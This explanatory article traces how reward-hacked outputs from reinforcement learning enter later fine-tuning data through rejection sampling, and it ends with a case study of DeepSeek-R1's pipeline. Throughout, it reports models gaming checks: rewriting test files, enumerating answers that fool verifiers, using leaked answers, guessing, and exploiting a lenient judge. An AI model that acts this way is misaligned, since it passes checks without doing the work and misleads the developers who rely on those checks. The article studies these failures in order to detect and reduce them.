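# How reward-hacked outputs pass into later rounds of fine-tuning data

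## How a model's outputs become its next training data

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which yields a base model. Further stages of training, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant that can answer questions, write code or operate software. Post-training relies mainly on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own responses, which are scored, and learns to produce ones that score higher. Developers often chain the two methods by sampling many outputs from a model that has gone through RL, discarding those that fail some check, and using the rest as examples for the next stage of SFT.

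The check can let through outputs that score well by cheating, as well as outputs that do the task properly but show an odd habit the score doesn't measure. The next model learns to imitate the cheating or the habit, and its own outputs may become training data for the model after it.

### What SFT and RL do to a model

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. It is given a folder with an empty function and a test file containing a few checks, such as that the median of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 2.5. An honest solution sorts the list and returns the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values when the list has even length. A dishonest one leaves the function broken and rewrites the test file so that every check passes whatever the function returns.

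SFT trains a model to reproduce example responses by raising the probability it assigns to each token, given the task and the tokens before it. It minimises −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the task, yₜ is the t-th token of the example response and π is the probability under the model. As Lambert (2026) explains in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the sum usually leaves out the task's tokens so that the model learns to write responses and not questions. The formula doesn't depend on whether the response is good. Training on a response that rewrites a test file therefore moves the model toward rewriting test files, just as training on an honest median function moves it toward sorting lists.

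RL trains a model on its own outputs, making those that get a higher reward more likely. Each complete output is called a rollout. In the median task, the reward might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. This score, which training uses, is the proxy reward. The true reward is whether the model did the task as intended, which training has no direct access to. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without doing the intended task, and an exploit is an output or method that does this, such as the rewritten test file. A quirk is a habit of style, format or language that the task does not need and that may or may not raise the reward. For example, a correct median function with comments that switch between English and Chinese has a quirk but no exploit.

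Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm, compares several rollouts for the same prompt. Each rollout gets an advantage A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages of four invented rollouts on the median task, first with a test file that the model can edit and then after the developer has locked the file.

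| Rollout | Reward (editable test) | Advantage | Reward (locked test) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Correct function, comments in two languages | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Function wrong for even-length lists | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |
| Broken function, rewritten test file | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |

When the model can edit the test file, RL reinforces the exploit as strongly as the correct function and penalizes the honest attempt that narrowly fails. Once the developer locks the file, the same algorithm makes the exploit less likely. RL can therefore train a bad output out of the model, provided that the reward scores it below the other rollouts in its group. If all four rollouts had rewritten the test file and passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

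SFT on the passing outputs has no such downward push. With the editable test, three of the four rollouts become training examples, and SFT treats all three as correct, including the exploit. With the locked test, the exploit is absent from the data. Its probability may still fall, since probabilities sum to one and the honest solutions gain, but no example marks it as wrong. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes mathematically how filtering and then fine-tuning approximates an RL update in which the failed samples contribute no gradient. *PACT* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools, similarly contrasts SFT, which makes a model follow fixed traces, with RL, which optimises the outcomes of the model's own rollouts. Fixed traces are judged once, before training starts, whereas RL scores each new attempt the model makes during training.

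Developers cannot avoid filtering by training on every run. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that adding failed runs to the training set makes coding agents worse, because the model learns to imitate their erroneous actions. An exploit that passes the filter can harm the model in the same way, but nobody has labelled it a failure.

### One round of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning

A round begins with a checkpoint (a version of a model saved at some point in training) produced by RL. The developer samples several outputs per prompt from it and keeps only those that pass an acceptance test, which is the rule, test suite or judge that decides which outputs enter the fine-tuning data. This process is called rejection sampling. The developer then runs SFT on the outputs that passed, and many pipelines follow this with another stage of RL.

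*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes a weather-reporting agent whose rollouts must meet three conditions to be accepted as training data. The answer must earn full credit from an automatic verifier, the server must have recorded at least one call to the tool that the question requires, and the final answer must be well-formed data with finite values. A rollout still qualifies if the model makes a coding error and then repairs it. A model with 4 billion parameters both earned full credit and used the required tool in 31.7% of its rollouts, and one with 27 billion did so in 55.0%. At most two rollouts per question are kept for each model. If more qualify, they are ranked by fewest execution errors, then fewest turns, then shortest response. The tool-call rule excludes rollouts in which the model guessed the right answer without looking anything up. The preference for shorter responses is unrelated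 to correctness, but it also affects what the next model imitates.

When the reward is a graded score instead of a pass or a fail, the developer also has to decide whether to compare responses within each prompt or across all prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the best response per prompt keeps one response to every prompt, even when all the responses to a prompt were poor. Taking the five best responses overall selects two from one prompt and none from another.

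Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (July 2026), a technical report on a model for robots and other physical agents, describes a complete round of this process. After a first stage of RL, the developers sampled four reasoning traces per question from the resulting checkpoint. They kept only traces whose final answers passed the reward already used in RL. A second language model scored the reasoning for coherence, repetition and grounding in the image, and rejected traces that took shortcuts. The selection also favoured questions on which the surviving traces agreed. The developers fine-tuned on the roughly one million remaining examples before a second stage of RL. Because the first criterion reuses the RL reward, an answer that had fooled the reward during RL would pass it again, and only the other two criteria could exclude it.

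Other reports describe the same practice more briefly. *GLM-5* (2026), which covers a general model for coding and agent work, states that its developers used expert RL and rejection sampling to improve their SFT data. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful runs from preliminary RL to the SFT data, and calls the result a "feedback loop".

### Why developers train on model outputs

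One motive is readability, because RL rewards results and a model can reach good results through text that people struggle to follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a base model, produced chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) that were hard to read and mixed several languages. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, DeepSeek added SFT and rejection sampling in its successor, DeepSeek-R1, to address these problems while keeping the reasoning ability.

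Rejection sampling also lets developers combine the skills of several models in one. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones, desktop computers and web browsers and works with visual tools. Its developers trained a separate RL specialist for each of these four domains, had each one generate runs in its own domain, and used a vision-language model to judge which runs had succeeded. Roughly 90,000 runs passed. The developers then fine-tuned a single model on those runs, weighting the domains equally, and it acquired the skills of all four specialists. It could also have picked up bad habits from any of them, and a single judge screened all the runs.

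It is also expensive to have people write out long worked solutions, whereas a trained model can generate solutions in bulk. RL is an expensive way to extend reasoning to many questions, and the Tencent report gives this as the reason for switching to rejection sampling after the first RL stage. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *RAFT* that the standard RL algorithm of the time kept four models in memory at once, while sampling, scoring and fine-tuning as separate steps needed only one at a time.

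Finally, developers can fine-tune a small model on a large model's outputs, which is called distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned a family of smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1, and reported that they outperformed small models it had trained directly with RL. Given that result, developers have little reason to stop distilling just because some of the samples may be flawed.

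### From board games to language models

Training a model on outputs it helped produce predates modern chatbots. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration on the board game Hex. A slow search procedure, the expert, looked ahead through possible moves and picked strong ones, and a neural network, the apprentice, learned to imitate those picks. The network then guided the search, which became stronger and supplied better moves for the next round of imitation. In one test, search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against plain search. Because the rules of Hex determine exactly who has won, there was little gap between proxy reward and true reward.

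Zelikman and colleagues applied the loop to written reasoning in STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). A model with 6 billion parameters wrote a rationale and an answer to each question, and they kept the rationales that led to the right answer, fine-tuned on them and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale, and left the hint out of the training example. The model reached 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. The researchers checked only the final answers because they assumed that rationales leading to correct answers are of better quality. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) write in *AdaSTaR* that flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer also enters the data, and that reinforcing it can degrade the model's reasoning.

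A year after STaR, RAFT replaced the answer key with a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response. For each prompt, the method samples K responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. It then fine-tunes the model on the selected responses and repeats the process. Dong and colleagues knew that an imperfect reward model can lead to reward hacking. They expected that developers could mitigate it by monitoring the selected samples, since the data is saved in a file that anyone on the team can read. This is an advantage over RL, where rollouts are generated and discarded during training, but it depends on a reader recognising an exploit on sight among what may now be a million examples.

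### Inheritance through the weights and through the data

What a model inherits from the previous one depends on where its training starts. If SFT continues from the RL checkpoint, the new model inherits through the weights (the numerical parameters that store what a network has learned), which already contain any tendency to rewrite test files. If SFT restarts from the base model or another checkpoint that predates RL, the new model inherits through the data alone, because only the kept examples connect it to the old one.

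Koh and colleagues find that some STaR-like methods keep training the current model in each round while others start over, and they call these approaches accumulating and resetting. RAFT accumulates. Zelikman and colleagues reset STaR to the original pretrained model in every round to avoid overfitting, and the basic version of expert iteration also restarts its imitation from scratch.

Filtering the data is a more complete remedy when training restarts from the base model than when it continues from the RL checkpoint. Suppose a reviewer removes every rewritten test file from the examples for the median task. A model that restarts from the base never sees the exploit, though it may still discover it independently in a later RL stage if the test file remains editable. A model that continues from the RL checkpoint keeps any tendency toward the exploit that its weights already hold, and clean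 examples reduce that tendency only indirectly, by making honest solutions more probable.

Recent reports differ on which checkpoint the final fine-tuning starts from. The Tencent developers restarted from their clean pretraining checkpoint because, they say, fine-tuning the RL model further would carry over its narrow range of outputs. MintAct's final fine-tuning starts from the earlier SFT model, so what the RL specialists learned can reach the final model only through their runs. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using a preliminary SFT model only to construct data, then training the final student from the pretrained checkpoint.

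*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open-source language models. For three of them, including the largest, the developers applied SFT to a merged RL model. Most of the SFT data came from two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, and during one phase of training the developers used all of it without filtering for correctness. Such a model can inherit habits from its own RL through the weights and from two unrelated model families through the data.

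On-policy distillation, a newer technique, doesn't use a file of accepted outputs. The student model writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward those of a teacher model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this technique entirely replaced a mixed-domain RL stage, using more than ten specialist teachers, each trained with its own SFT and RL. Lambert describes the approach as popular but far from universal. In principle, a teacher's exploit can still reach the student, because the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities and there is no acceptance test to block the exploit.

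## Why acceptance tests let exploits through

Exploits already earn a high proxy reward, so an acceptance test that resembles that reward will usually pass them. Honest attempts often fail the test, especially on difficult tasks. Rejection sampling can therefore leave the fine-tuning data with a larger share of exploits than the model's unfiltered outputs had.

### The odds of an exploit after one selection step

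Suppose that a share h of a model's outputs for some prompt are exploits. An exploit passes the acceptance test with probability a_x, and any other output passes with probability a_c. Those other outputs include honest attempts that get the task wrong, so a_c is low when the task is hard. Exploits that pass make up h·a_x of all samples, and other outputs that pass make up (1 − h)·a_c. Dividing the two gives the odds of an exploit among the kept outputs:

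odds after selection = h/(1 − h) × a_x/a_c

The odds that an output is an exploit are h/(1 − h) before selection, and the test multiplies them by a_x/a_c. This raises the share of exploits whenever a_x exceeds a_c, and eliminates them only if a_x is zero. In the invented example below, 2% of the outputs are exploits, and exploits always pass.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
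| Exploits that pass | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Honest attempts that pass | 882 of 980 (90%) | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| Kept outputs | 902 | 69 |
| Contamination rate | 2.2% | 29% |

The model cheats equally often on both kinds of prompt. On the hard prompts, the test rejects nearly all the honest attempts, so exploits make up a larger share of the accepted data. A test that wrongly rejects correct work also raises this share. If a strict formatting rule cut the honest pass rate on the easy prompts from 90% to 70%, contamination there would rise from 2.2% to 2.8%.

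Real models also tend to cheat more when a task is hard, so h rises as a_c falls. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles that required inferring a general rule about trains, such as that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed each train's direction, and the checker accepted the list. Across all models, there were 40 such answers in difficulty levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, saw OpenAI's o4-mini cheat on arithmetic puzzles when it could not find a solution.

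The same arithmetic applies to all wrong outputs, including those that don't involve cheating. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses α for the probability that an output is correct and ε for the probability that the test accepts a wrong one. If the test accepts every correct output, the wrong share of accepted outputs is (1 − α)ε/(α + (1 − α)ε). If ε is 1%, about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong when the model succeeds on half of its attempts, and about 50% when it succeeds on one in a hundred.

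Rao and colleagues then tested the prediction. They sampled up to eight solutions per maths problem from a model with 8 billion parameters and accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. Mathematicians read 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems. They judged 28% to be wrong where the first two attempts included one pass and one failure, 35% where the first pass took three or four attempts, and 49% where it took five to eight. With samples this small, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise to 49%. The figures probably overstate contamination in an ordinary dataset, because the groups left out problems that the model solved every time.

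### Keeping one output per prompt

Suppose half of a developer's prompts are like the easy ones in the table and half are like the hard ones. Keeping every accepted output gives 40 exploits among 971 examples, or 4.1%, because the easy prompts supply most of the data. Developers often cap the number of outputs per prompt to prevent this imbalance, as the weather-agent project did. If the cap is one, each hard prompt with an accepted output counts as much as an easy prompt, and contamination moves toward 15.6%, the average of 2.2% and 29%.

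The probability that a prompt yields at least one accepted output rises with the number of samples per prompt, K. If a share s of samples pass, that probability is 1 − (1 − s)^K. For the hard prompts, s is 6.9%.

| Samples per prompt | Hard prompts that contribute an example | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 7.5% |
| 16 | 68% | 13.1% |
| 64 | 99% | 15.5% |

Drawing more samples brings in hard prompts that would otherwise have contributed nothing, but it does not change the odds that the accepted output for a given prompt is an exploit. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that if the developer keeps resampling until an output passes, the share of correct outputs converges to the verifier's precision, which is the proportion of accepted outputs that are correct. The damage is limited when few samples are drawn. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves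 that false acceptances reduce the share of tasks solved by at most the average false-acceptance rate multiplied by the number of samples. With four samples, a test that accepts 1% of wrong outputs therefore lowers that share by at most four percentage points.

Balancing the data by difficulty also raises contamination. If the developer takes half of the examples from hard prompts, the contamination rate in this example is 15.6%, regardless of how many outputs each prompt supplies. Dropping hard prompts brings the rate back toward 2.2%, but the next model gets no examples of the tasks on which it most needs to improve.

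Some evidence suggests that the extra examples do not always help. When Rao and colleagues raised the number of samples from 2 to 16 for Llama-3.1-8B, they obtained three times as much training data, but the model's average maths score fell from 21.7 to 20.7. They trained on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions instead of using SFT. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses. They also discuss another possible cause, that rare solutions are further from what the model would normally write and so require larger changes to it.

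### Where exploits come from

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of loophole: those in the verifier, those in the prompt or its surroundings, and those that arise because a task has few possible answers.

The flawed verifier for the train puzzles tested only whether an answer reproduced the trains' directions. When Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and reapplied the same answers, genuine rules still worked and the lists failed. Code verifiers can have cruder defects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) discusses verifiers that run only the tests visible to the model, or that treat printed output as evidence that a program works. If a verifier runs only the visible tests, a program for the median task described earlier could pass by returning stored answers to them. Some defects affect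 only particular inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, mentions a maths checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

A prompt can also leak the answer. Wang and colleagues disguised the correct answers to maths problems as problem ID numbers. In one case the model wrote a plausible derivation that ended at the leaked answer, 6, without mentioning the ID. When the researchers removed the hint, it answered 5. Outside the laboratory, coding agents have found the solution to a programming task in later versions of the same code repository. Because the leaked answer is correct, even a perfect answer checker would accept it.

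When a task has few possible answers, a model can pass by guessing. Suppose a model can work out 10% of a set of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. Its guesses pass 20% of the time, so correct guesses make up 18% of its outputs and reasoned answers 10%. Although each guess is unlikely to pass, the model guesses so often that about 64% of the accepted outputs are guesses, each with a chain of thought that appears to justify it.

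Flawed reasoning can reach the right answer even when the possible answers are unlimited. One of Rao and colleagues' problems asks for the integer part a of √2, and for 1/b, where b is the fractional part. An accepted response correctly computes 1/0.414214, then wrongly simplifies it to 1/√2, writes some meaningless fractions and finishes with 2.414, which is correct to three decimal places. Rejection sampling keeps such a response if it checks only the final answer, as does the version described in *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026). Gupta and Joshi note that whether this counts as a verifier error depends on what the developer meant to reward. The flawed derivation matters for fine-tuning because the next model learns it along with the answer.

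### How often verifiers accept wrong outputs

Verifiers that compare a final answer with a reference by fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on maths and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But the rules missed correct answers in unfamiliar formats, and on one challenging dataset they recognised only 78% of correct answers. The 99% precision is compatible with the 28% to 49% that Rao's mathematicians found, though both studies used answer matching, because Huang and colleagues checked whether the final answer was right, whereas the mathematicians judged the whole response.

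Developers can have a language model re-examine the answers that the rules reject to recover the correct ones, but language models accept more mistakes than the rules do. Huang and colleagues found that 10% to 34% of the answers added this way were wrong, depending on the model. In a check of 1,000 solutions per group, Rao and colleagues found that language-model judges identified at most about half as many bad solutions as mathematicians did.

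The table below estimates the share of kept outputs that would be wrong, using published error rates and the odds formula. The maths verifier figures come from studies that Gupta and Joshi survey. The code test figures come from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), which measured 257 problems before and after adding tests. The estimates assume that error rates are the same on easy and hard prompts, which is probably optimistic.

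| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong share of kept outputs if 90% of samples are correct | Same, if 10% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, maths | 0% | 89.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge, maths | 33.6% | 83.8% | 4.3% | 78% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM), maths | 2.0% | 60.8% | 0.4% | 23% |
| Original code tests | 8.3% | 99.99% | 0.9% | 43% |
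| Code tests with additions | 2.1% | 90.0% | 0.3% | 17% |

The additional code tests reject about a tenth of correct solutions, but they still reduce contamination because they cut the rate at which wrong solutions are accepted by a much larger factor. The table also shows that a verifier's precision depends on how often the model is right, so precision on one dataset is a poor guide to precision on another.

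Test suites also vary from task to task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled solutions to short Python problems that come with about three tests each. Of the solutions that passed, 15.3% failed a larger suite of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang marked 77 of 250 training problems as having weak tests, then trained a small model with RL on all 250. On the marked problems, 45.9% of the accepted rollouts failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the others. A detailed audit found that only about half of these failures were wrong programs, because the larger suite had faults of its own. In 11.9% of the groups of eight rollouts with at least one pass, every passing rollout failed the larger suite. If one passing output were kept per prompt, the output kept from any such group would be suspect.

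Most measurements of a verifier's error rate use a fixed collection of outputs, whereas RL searches for outputs that the verifier will accept. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which researchers submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of a solution. As judges, Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. An ordinary model would seldom write such a response, but in one RL run with a susceptible judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". This would have been hard to predict from the judge's average error rate on ordinary mistakes.

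### When the acceptance test is also the RL reward

A developer who reuses the RL reward as the acceptance test is applying it to outputs that have already adapted to it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how the mixture of correct outputs and exploits changes during RL with a fixed verifier that accepts all correct outputs. Let p be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, q the share of accepted outputs that are exploits, and z = log(q/(1 − q)) the log-odds of an exploit among accepted outputs. They find that

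dz/dt = p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

where s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in which to change the weights to make exploits, correct outputs and rejected outputs more likely. The term with q is never negative and, other things equal, grows as exploits become more common, so RL can reinforce a popular exploit faster than a rare one. The product before it can have either sign. It is positive if changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct outputs, for instance because both depend on the same coding skills. When it is sufficiently negative, the share of exploits falls.

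If the developer then keeps every output that passes the same verifier, the contamination rate of the fine-tuning data is q, which can be small. In Zhang's experiment, the share of accepted rollouts that failed the larger suite did not grow over 400 training steps, and the model had been writing the same kinds of wrong program before RL began. In Countdown-Code, nearly all of o4-mini's outputs passed, and exploits made up about 1.2% of the outputs kept after filtering on the proxy reward.

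However, the developer cannot determine q from the training logs. Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, the prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients recorded during RL would be the same whether the accepted outputs were all correct or partly exploits. Estimating q therefore requires information from another source, such as an audit of some of the accepted outputs.

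Wang and colleagues' experiments show what can happen when outputs are selected only for correct answers. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on prompts that leaked the answer, and stopped RL before cheating became dominant. They then sampled outputs from the model and fine-tuned it on a random subset of those with correct answers. To measure honest ability, they counted only answers that remained correct when a false hint replaced the true one. On maths, honest accuracy rose from 30.5% to 32.0%, far short of the 48.4% that a model reached by training on prompts without leaks. On coding, honest accuracy fell from 19.6% to 15.9%, while accuracy with the leak present rose from 49.5% to 54.6%. Fine-tuning continued from the RL checkpoint, so some of the cheating may have carried over in the weights rather than come from the data.

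Using an acceptance test that differs from the RL reward can considerably reduce contamination. Suppose that RL has raised exploits to 30% of outputs, and that honest attempts pass either test 90% of the time. If developers reuse the reward as the test, all the exploits pass and make up 32% of the accepted outputs. With a different test that rejects 90% of exploits, they make up 4.5%. The improvement depends on the two tests having different weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, made such similar errors that their votes were worth about two independent ones. Developers can also run exploit detectors on the outputs that pass the acceptance test.

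### Quirks that the test ignores

If a quirk doesn't affect whether an output passes, outputs with and without it are accepted at the same rate (a_x = a_c), so selection leaves its odds unchanged. If RL has produced a model that uses some odd phrase in 30% of its answers to a prompt, then on average 30% of the accepted answers will contain it. The next model can learn the phrase even if the test doesn't favour it. A more accurate test wouldn't help, because the phrase doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

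This holds for each prompt separately, but the share in the whole dataset can still change. Suppose a quirk appears in 10% of answers to easy prompts, which pass 90% of the time, and in 50% of answers to hard prompts, which pass 5% of the time. With equal numbers of easy and hard samples, 30% have the quirk. Keeping every accepted output reduces the share to 12%, because most of the data then comes from easy prompts. Keeping one accepted output per prompt, with enough samples to find one for every prompt, brings it back to 30%.

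A test that checks only correctness also selects for brevity, because the two are correlated. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) finds that correct outputs are shorter than incorrect ones in every set of tasks it examines. If 30% of answers are terse, and terse answers pass 60% of the time while others pass 50%, then 34% of the passing answers are terse. Repeated rounds of selection can raise that share further. A rule that prefers the shortest passing answer, like the one in the weather-agent project, also raises it.

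## What passed between the training stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is one of the few large models whose developers described what they kept, rewrote and discarded between training stages. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and its supplement, text written by one model became training data for the next at two points, first as a dataset of a few thousand examples and later as one of about 800,000. Both times, the developers selected outputs with correct answers and then removed or rewrote text that was hard to read. They also saw a model exploit a reward model for helpfulness, but they began using that reward only after collecting the larger dataset.

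### Five models from one base

The pipeline produced five models, all descended from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with RL alone, using fixed rules that rewarded correct answers and putting the reasoning between required tags. The developers avoided neural reward models at this stage because the model might learn to exploit them during large-scale RL, and retraining a reward model would take more computing time and complicate the pipeline. R1-Zero was strong at maths and coding, but its reasoning was hard to read, as described earlier, so the developers used its outputs as raw material for a new model.

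The table lists the models in order, using DeepSeek's names for the three intermediate ones. The scores are the percentages of medium and hard problems each model solved on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems.

| Model | Starting weights | Training | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RL | 58.8 | 17.1 |
| Dev1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on thousands of examples | 73.3 | 23.2 |
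| Dev2 | Dev1 | RL | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL | 83.5 | 34.4 |

Dev2 and R1 each started from the weights of the model before it, while Dev1 and Dev3 received only text from earlier models, because both rounds of SFT started from the base model. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model that DeepSeek had built earlier on the same base, helped prepare that text by rewriting and judging examples and writing some itself.

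### Rewriting R1-Zero's outputs

Dev1's training examples are called cold-start data because they give the next stage of RL a readable model to start from. The developers sampled several outputs from R1-Zero for each of thousands of reasoning prompts, using a temperature of 1.0, which is relatively high and makes the outputs more varied. They kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. For maths, they used the algebra software SymPy to compare expressions, so an answer could pass even if written differently from the reference. Other rules filtered out repetition and language mixing.

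DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the outputs that passed. Its instructions included "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." R1-Zero's closing summaries gave only the final answer, so DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a short worked solution for each one. Human annotators had first rewritten some reasoning traces in a more natural, conversational style as examples for the model. People then checked the model's rewritten outputs.

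The developers had to create test cases for the programming problems because the contest websites do not publish theirs. They collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, and had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. They discarded any test that correct human submissions failed, then chose from the rest those that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. This reduces the risk of both rejecting correct programs and accepting incorrect ones. However, the tests were chosen to catch mistakes that human contestants made, and a model trained with RL may make different ones.

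The cold-start data came partly from R1-Zero. The developers also tried prompting models directly for long answers with reflection and verification, and had DeepSeek-V3 write short answers to sums such as 1 + 2. The exact composition of the dataset is unknown (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*), so it is impossible to say how much of Dev1's behaviour came from R1-Zero and how much from other models or the annotators.

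### What rewriting can repair

Rewriting has an advantage over rejection when a quirk is more common on some prompts than on others. Suppose language mixing affects 10% of correct answers to easy questions and 50% of correct answers to hard ones. Rejecting the mixed answers would skew the data toward easy questions, while translating them would remove the mixing and keep the hard examples. Translation can also fix a trace written entirely in the wrong language, which a rule against mixing might miss.

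The rewriting step could preserve exploits and lucky guesses. For the worked solutions, DeepSeek instructed DeepSeek-V3 to stay faithful to the given reasoning, add no steps and not try to solve the question itself. These instructions make sense if the reasoning is sound, but if it reaches the right answer by an invalid route, as in the √2 example above, a model that follows them produces a tidier version of the same invalid argument. A human checker may then find the flaw harder to notice, because the meaningless steps no longer look messy. The annotators may have caught such cases, but DeepSeek published no count of corrections.

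Rewriting also adds habits to the data, both the rewriter's own and those its instructions ask for. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid first-person pronouns. DeepSeek wanted reasoning in the first person because users find it more intuitive and engaging, and R1 uses "I" more often. The developers acknowledge that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and they attribute R1's vivid reasoning mainly to their own design choices. They also acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have had potential that the human style they preferred would limit.

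In this documented case, developers deliberately put a stylistic habit into the training data, and the final model shows it. For similar reasons, Marjanović and colleagues caution that curated data may explain much of R1's human-like reasoning, so readers cannot assume that RL discovered it independently. The same process could spread a habit that nobody chose, if it appeared often enough in the rewritten text.

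### Selecting the larger dataset

After the cold-start SFT, the developers trained Dev1 with RL on maths, coding, science and logic problems, adding a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. When performance on these problems stopped improving, they sampled several responses per prompt from the resulting checkpoint, Dev2, and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples.

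The test for accepting outputs into the fine-tuning data was broader than the reward used in RL. During RL, the developers had used only problems with answers that fixed rules could check. They then added problems that rules could not handle. For some of these, they gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and asked it for an analysis followed by a verdict.

The judge's instructions defined an answer as correct if its reasoning and conclusion both agreed fully with the reference, and as incorrect if it contained major errors in key steps or in the conclusion, or missed the point of the question. An answer with the right conclusion but a small mistake in its reasoning fits neither definition, so the judge had to grade such answers without guidance.

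The language model judge played a different role from the neural reward models DeepSeek had earlier decided to avoid. It screened a batch of outputs once, and Dev2 had never trained against it, so Dev2 could not have learned its weaknesses. The developers also found that comparing an answer with a known reference was fairly resistant to reward hacking, especially when the answer was a phrase or one sentence. They considered the method less suitable for long or open-ended writing.

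For problems with rule-based checks, the acceptance test may have had the same weaknesses as the RL reward. Multiple-choice science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess would pass 12.5% to 25% of the time.

The developers then removed chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. These rules concern readability, not whether the reasoning is valid, so they would keep a well-formatted guess and remove a sound solution with one overly long paragraph.

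The remaining examples, roughly 200,000, covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. Many came from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. For some tasks, the developers prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a chain of thought before its answer, asking for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and attention to what the user might need but had not said. Human annotators checked these outputs for accuracy. Simple messages such as "hello" got no chain of thought.

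The supplement gives the number and average length of the examples in each domain. The token shares below follow from those figures.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
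| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22.1% | 5.9% |

The table shows that general examples make up more than a fifth of the dataset but only about 6% of its tokens. If training weights every token equally, the long reasoning traces influence the next model far more than the example counts suggest. Guessing on science questions could do only limited harm, because even if a third of the science examples were lucky guesses, they would make up about 0.4% of the dataset.

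The kinds of task also affect which reward hacks could have entered the data. Nearly all the examples consist of one question and one response, and contest programs had to pass tests that the model could not see. In that format, the model could not rewrite a test file as in the median example. The data is more likely to contain guesses, invalid arguments that reach correct answers, and programs that pass incomplete tests.

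### What DeepSeek did not measure

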